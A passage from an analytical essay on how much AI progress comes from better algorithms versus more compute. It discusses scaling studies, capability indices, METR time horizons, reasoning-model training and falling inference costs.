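The total is very sensitive to the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25 percent in either direction, holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error of each exponent is at most 0.001, but this doesn't account for the possibility that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. Better tuning might steepen the LSTM's curve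 and shrink the Transformer's lead.

Other evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, and studies in which other design changes had almost no effect on the exponent. The Transformer's advantage probably grew over the range they tested. The factor of 352 is little more than a guess, but the two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the gain in every variant they tried.

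### A worked example

Suppose the reducible error of an old method (its loss above the unavoidable minimum) falls as C^−0.05, and that of a new method falls as C^−0.06. Compute is counted in multiples of the amount at which the two curves cross. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs only C^(5/6), because

(C^(5/6))^−0.06 = C^−0.05

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore C / C^(5/6) = C^(1/6).

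| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method, for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁵ | 10 |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 100 |

The gain can grow from tenfold to hundredfold without a new idea. A developer who keeps using the new method and increases compute fourfold a year goes from 10⁵ to 10¹⁰ in a little over eight years. Over that time, the developer's efficiency seems to improve by 32 percent a year compared with the old method, but does not improve compared with the new one.

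Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in their own projections. A series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, trained with increasing compute, gains 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Rapid past progress therefore doesn't guarantee that today's methods are still improving. The choice of reference may also help explain why estimates based on matching GPT-2, a small model by current standards, give a slower rate than those that follow the leading models.

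The example also shows why there is no single correct way to divide the credit between algorithms and compute. Suppose a developer moves from the old method at 10⁵ units of compute to the new one at 10¹⁰. The result is as good as the old method would give at 10¹², so effective compute has grown by a factor of 10⁷.

- If the developer changes method before adding compute, the change is worth a factor of 10 and the compute 10⁶. Algorithms get 14 percent of the credit on a logarithmic scale.
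- If the developer adds compute before changing method, the compute is worth 10⁵ and the change 100. Algorithms get 29 percent.

A factor of ten in the gain exists only because the developer both improved its methods and increased its compute. The historical estimates measure methods at the compute levels of their time, much as in the second calculation, so they attribute this shared part to algorithms. Compute's 62 percent share of the combined gain for 2012–2023 therefore probably understates how much progress would have been lost if compute had not grown.

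### Bias in the historical record

Another weakness of the 22,000-fold estimate, which does not depend on scale, is that it assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that a laboratory tries its methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use, so the quality of the methods affects both amounts.

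The bias could go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of their skill to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods instead let laboratories beat their rivals with less data, the regression overstates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real dates and data sizes and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

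One comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In experiments that hold the method fixed, reducible loss falls as roughly the 0.37th power of the amount of data, while the historical regression implies a power of only about 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by this power, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

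Taken literally, his correction would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over eleven years. That is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured on tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large. But the comparison is a good reason to treat the historical rate as less certain than its published interval suggests.

### Compute as an input to research

Growing compute may also have affected which methods people invented. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. This may be partly because researchers who expected larger computers looked for methods that suited larger computers. If compute had not grown, they might have put the same effort into methods for small models. The 20-fold gain at small scale would then understate what they could have achieved.

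In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) add that much research on model design was meant to make large training runs possible. Large runs can fail because the adjustments to the network become unstable or the chips run out of memory. A method that prevents such failures may save no compute in a small experiment but be essential in a large one.

Large experiments also make some discoveries easier. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that a laboratory limited to 10¹⁹ operations would have seen almost no difference between Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's. Forethought argues that, with today's compute, researchers could hardly miss the improvement over an LSTM from even a badly built Transformer.

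The answer affects whether better researchers, human or artificial, could keep progress going with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the rest went to experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily research labour can replace that compute, using the elasticity of substitution, as Nordhaus did for computing and labour. If the elasticity is near 0, extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

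In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on leading models, the elasticity of substitution between them is close to 0. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data on wages and research compute are poor, and the result depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Small experiments may not always show this, because the benefits of some methods depend on scale, but researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from a series of small runs.

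### Differences between developers

If algorithms and compute can't be fully separated over time, comparing developers might still show which matters more at a given moment. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the 57-subject test, and fitted

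ln[score / (1 − score)] = constant + b × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a score by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. The period term captures the effect of methods that everyone shares. The developer term captures what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", a company's lasting advantage over others using the same compute.

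Among the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and growth in compute alone could account for the whole rise in the top score. Shared algorithmic progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period, while the compute used for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in performance, and the developer explained about 14 percent. Almost half of the variation was specific to individual models. Even within one company, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a low score of 15 percent (after correcting for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. Compute was therefore the main difference between the best models and the rest, but better methods mattered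 a great deal for making good small models.

Some of the apparent efficiency advantage of certain developers comes from other companies' compute. Microsoft's models come out about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, the largest advantage in the study. But some of them were trained on textbooks generated by OpenAI's models, and the regression does not count the compute behind those textbooks.

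The figure of 5,000 also looks too high if it compares the two models that Mertens and colleagues use to represent the frontier, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times as many as Grok 4's training run, the largest known. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so any figure for its compute is an estimate. A lower estimate would reduce the share of GPT-4.5's score that the regression attributes to compute.

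A deeper limitation is that the equation adds the logarithm of compute to the effects of period and developer, so it assumes the independence that Gundlach and colleagues dispute. The regression has no term for methods that work better at large scale, and it may credit their extra gain to compute alone. We therefore cannot tell from the 80 to 90 percent figure how much of the rise in the top score would have happened with the methods of 2022.

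### Tests at larger scale

Patel and Han have come closest to separating the inputs by experiment. They took seven published recipes for training language models and seven collections of text, each state of the art at some point between 2019 and 2025. They trained a model on every combination using about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a smaller set of models using up to 10¹⁹. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

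They conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. (The match with the 88 percent from Gundlach and colleagues is a coincidence.) But effects that add in test scores do not necessarily multiply when measured in compute. Together, the newest recipe and text improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, which overstates the combined gain, as also happened when Gundlach and colleagues removed components.

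Their experiment compares recipes with data at a given budget, so it does not show how either interacts with compute. Its largest runs also used less than a thousandth of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to for 2023. Patel and Han think careful text filtering may matter less for larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. Forethought cites a paper that found this effect, with filtering becoming useless given enough compute. Scale dependence can therefore also make an improvement look more valuable in small experiments than it is in large models.

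Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on other studies, that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, but the gain seems to grow with compute. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰. The papers disagree about the size of the gain, but it grows with compute in each. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total of 3,360 to about 11,800, and scale-dependent changes would then account for 97 percent of it.

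Nobody has a comparable curve for reasoning models. Forethought thinks their trial-and-error training is probably scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed sometimes before a developer can reward it for succeeding. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, similarly thinks the method began to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

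### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would vary methods and compute together. Researchers would train an LSTM, an early Transformer and a current design at several compute budgets, perhaps from 10¹⁷ to 10²² operations. They would tune each design equally well at every budget and repeat the runs with old and new text. If the newer design saved the same proportion of compute at every budget, the assumption that algorithms and compute contribute independently would hold, and the usual division of credit would be fair. If the saving grew with the budget, its growth would measure the gain that depends on algorithms and compute together.

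Training an LSTM to compare with a Transformer would not be very expensive by industry standards. An Nvidia H100 doing useful work 40 percent of the time would need about 7,000 hours for a run of 10²² operations, which costs $21,000 at $3 an hour. An LSTM would cost more because it processes words in order, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle. Tuning would multiply the cost, and it would be hard to prove that the LSTM had been tuned as well as the Transformer.

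Such an experiment could measure the methods that people have invented, but not the ones they would have invented with less compute. To study the latter, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and experimental compute, and replacing some human researchers with AI systems to reduce the cost. Whitfill suggests looking for events that change a laboratory's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be such an event, if the laboratory did not change its research in response. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be guesses, though at least as good as most outsiders could make.

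## Have AI capabilities followed compute since 2024?

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate the effects of methods and compute. Developers have released more than a hundred models since the start of 2024, which allow a rougher test. If training compute drives progress, the best models should have improved about as fast as their training compute grew.

Capability is hard to measure over several years. Epoch AI estimates that models tend to saturate a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) within one to three years, after which scores no longer distinguish the best models. Percentages are also a poor unit for measuring progress. Fogelson and colleagues consider a question whose answer takes T tokens, all of which must be right. If the model's reducible loss per token is L, it succeeds with probability e^(−LT), so its error rate is roughly LT when errors are rare. Halving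 the error rate therefore means halving the loss, which takes about 90 times as much training compute by the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Going from 90 to 95 percent takes that 90-fold increase, and so does going from 95 to 97.5 percent, a gain of half as many points. Compute therefore seems to stop helping near the top of a percentage scale, even though each 90-fold increase still halves the error rate.

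The right scale depends on the user. A programmer who checks an AI system's code every few hours wants accuracy, which can't exceed 100 percent, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible task cares about task length, which has no such limit.

Compute figures are also scarce. Starting with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing the size and training compute of its leading models. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, data on training operations are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

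### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

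Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have been tested on both. Suppose an early model scores 90 percent on an old test and 10 percent on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The model is then 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 22 below the new one's, so the new test is 44 points harder. A later model that scores 60 percent on the new test is 4 points above that test's difficulty, which puts it 26 points ahead of the early model, even if it was never tested on the old one.

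Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as an estimate. The calculation doesn't use compute or release dates, so a link between the index and compute can't be an artefact of the formula.

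The index's main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two tested different kinds of skill. Those correlations are high enough to make an average useful, but a model can still be better at some skills than others. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's did the reverse. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), its researchers tried six models in November on tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard they expect of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on the index.

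### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon has a unit that people understand. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reads an 80 percent horizon off this curve. If β were 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be about a fifth of the 50 percent one, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about two hours.

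Nearly all the tasks involve software, and the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that developers concentrate their effort there. Long tasks are also scarce. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When a model completes most of these, the position of its curve depends on a few failures. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, after an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

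### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The later pace was about 15 points a year, so the earlier one was about 8. In Epoch AI's newer data, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024.

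| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The index rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, so the pace has been steady or slightly faster since the change in 2024. The GPT-6 Astra value comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model.

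METR's figures also show faster growth in recent years. These come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026):

| Models released since | Horizon doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last row is probably too high. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and other estimates of the recent doubling time are about four months. The index supports this slower rate. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. By the same rule, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 38 hours, more than twice the longest horizon that METR considers measurable.

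Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that they appear to have driven it on three of the four measures examined. However, the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster METR trend to February or March 2024, six months before o1-preview, and finds several models without built-in reasoning on that trend. The estimated start can easily be off by some months because the trend is fitted to so few record-setting models, but better training data or methods may have contributed before reasoning did.

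### What compute alone would predict

Comparing this record with compute requires knowing how many index points a given increase in compute adds when methods stay the same. Meta's Llama models, which Ho and colleagues used for a similar calculation, provide a rough estimate. The last column shows the change in Epoch AI's score per tenfold increase in training compute.

| Generation | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Ratio of compute | Difference in index | Points per tenfold increase |
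|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7 and 65 billion | 13 | 13.8 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 70 billion | 10 | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 405 billion | 51 | 13.6 | 8 |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 of a power of ten, it adds 6 to 11 points a year to the index at these rates. The index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024, so compute could in principle account for the whole rise. Since then the index has risen by 14 or more points a year, at least 3 more than compute would explain even at the highest of these rates.

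The lower end of the range is probably more accurate for leading models. The return was smallest in Llama 3.1, whose largest model is closest to them in scale. Six points a year is also the pace Epoch AI finds for the best models without built-in reasoning. If the lower end is right, compute accounts for less than half of the recent rise, though three model families from one company can't establish a general rate.

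METR's time horizon has also grown faster relative to training compute since 2024. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles every 157 days. For each doubling of compute, the time horizon doubled about 0.8 times over the whole period since 2019, but between 1.3 and 1.8 times since 2024, depending on whether its recent doubling time is four months or 89 days. Because this ratio has changed so much, it is a poor basis for forecasting capability from training compute.

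### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The clearest exception to the old pattern came from OpenAI, which released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 just over five months later. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the index, equal to two years of progress at the rate for models without reasoning. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train. This is an informed estimate, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model.

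Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers had long used nearly all their training compute on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but by late 2024 they had learned to get large gains from later stages. Applying these methods to a smaller model was quicker and cheaper than applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's competitors were moving fast. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary because the later stages would eventually become expensive too. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't check this forecast.

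Other models fit the same pattern. Grok 4, whose training run in 2025 was the largest known, scores 147. That is no higher than OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, and 3 points below GPT-5, released a month later.

DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it built two models from the same base model. V3, released in December 2024, scores 133 on the index. R1, which DeepSeek made by giving the base model further training in reasoning, scores nearly 140, and the two models' 90 percent ranges do not overlap. DeepSeek reports that the further training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. A 5 percent increase in training compute therefore came with a gain of 6.6 points, for which the Llama families would have needed 3 to 7 times as much compute. DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed experiments. R1 also writes much longer answers, so some of the gain came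 from compute used to answer questions, which is not counted as training.

### Compute after initial training

In initial training, a model gets a correction for every token of text. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens may yield only one piece of information: whether the answer was right. The developer pays for every attempt, including failed ones.

Counting only the compute used for initial training leaves out reinforcement learning, and even the total can be misleading. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for initial training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9 percent, though the model may improve a great deal. The next two tenfold increases raise the total to 200 and then to 1,100. The first increases required little extra compute only because the starting amount was small, so the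 steep gains of 2024 and 2025 may be a poor guide to the return on later ones.

Reasoning also uses compute whenever someone runs the model. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer and 4 × 10¹⁵ for one that includes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. A hundred billion of the longer answers would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly as many as training Grok 4 took.

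OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more compute on each answer, give some idea of how much running a model longer helps. On Epoch AI's index, the Pro version scores higher than the ordinary one by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These gains are small compared with the gain from teaching a model to reason, and the ranges for each pair overlap. However, the ordinary versions already reason at length, so the comparison leaves out the first and probably most valuable part of the extra compute.

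### Is reasoning too expensive?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these new uses of compute give a poor return. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to think longer. Users pay for that longer thinking each time they use a model, whereas a developer pays for a larger training run only once.

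Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, one for reinforcement learning and one for thinking time. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take a 10,000-fold increase. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Since he also thinks growth in initial training has stalled, he expects compute to bring slower progress from now on.

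Ord's case rests heavily on two charts for one early model and one contest, and the index has kept rising as fast as before since he published it in October 2025. Developers may have made reinforcement learning more efficient, returned to larger initial training runs, or spent enough to overcome the poor return. If they have mostly spent more, he could still be right about what comes next.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied to the point about running costs. According to gu-log, he used results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to show that newer models reach the same score while generating far less text. He estimated that the cost of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs ten times too much to be useful becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months.

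This answers the claim that reasoning will stay expensive, but it doesn't show that the next improvement will be cheap. Ord writes about the cost of reaching a new level of capability, while Denain writes about the cost of a level that some model has already reached.

### What falling prices measure

Estimates of how fast token prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying analysis found yearly declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Price per token can mislead for reasoning models, because a model with cheap tokens may use twenty times as many.

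Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this by collecting the prices of running whole benchmarks. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this came from cheaper hardware and part from competition, which forces companies to accept smaller profits. To exclude both, they looked only at open models, which any company can offer to run, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. About a threefold improvement a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. If computing also becomes 1.43 times cheaper each year, algorithms and hardware together account for a 4.3-fold fall, leaving a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 for competition and other influences.

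Even the threefold figure doesn't measure how much less compute a capability needs. Training a small model on extra text, or on a larger model's answers, makes it cheaper to run but takes more compute beforehand. Prices can therefore fall while training compute for the same capability stays level or rises.

A model's token price may reveal little about what the model costs to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, lists token prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. OpenAI claims that the new Astra also scores 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The lower token price explains only a small part of that saving. Most must come from shorter answers and a larger discount on input that the system has already processed. OpenAI sells these models and chose which tests to report, so its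 figures are weak evidence of how fast costs are falling in general.

At the frontier, however, costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more costly models. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI says that reasoning models keep improving as people spend more on running them. Finding out what the best model can do therefore grows more expensive, even though any fixed level of performance soon becomes cheap. Developers are buying more compute to stay ahead, so a forecaster who looks only at falling prices would wrongly conclude that compute matters less each year.

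### Which measure of compute still works?

Initial training compute still predicts capability among models that one developer trains the same way, as the Llama generations show. It no longer predicts how leading models from different developers rank, or even how successive OpenAI models do. Total training compute, including reinforcement learning, should predict capability better, but the DeepSeek comparison shows that an operation in a later training stage can improve capability far more than one in initial training. Any formula would also need to include the compute used for each answer, because the same model can get different scores at different settings.

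Effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, does not solve the problem, because researchers infer that efficiency partly from the capabilities they want to predict. Operation counts are also becoming a poor guide to how much work the world's chips can do. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of 8-bit operations that chips could perform grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's newer measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit a model writing a long answer.

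A proper test would require four counts of computing operations for each model: those used for initial training, for reinforcement learning (including failed attempts), by other models to write its training data, and per answer in the tests that produced its published scores. The test would still work if developers rounded these counts to the nearest factor of two. Results for several smaller models trained by the same method would show how much of a new model's lead came from its size.

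Cunningham and colleagues ask each company to report figures that would help explain the rest: how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides its research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of its technical advances AI systems produce. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these figures secret, but totals published a year late would still let outsiders check whether the returns on compute are falling as Ord expects.
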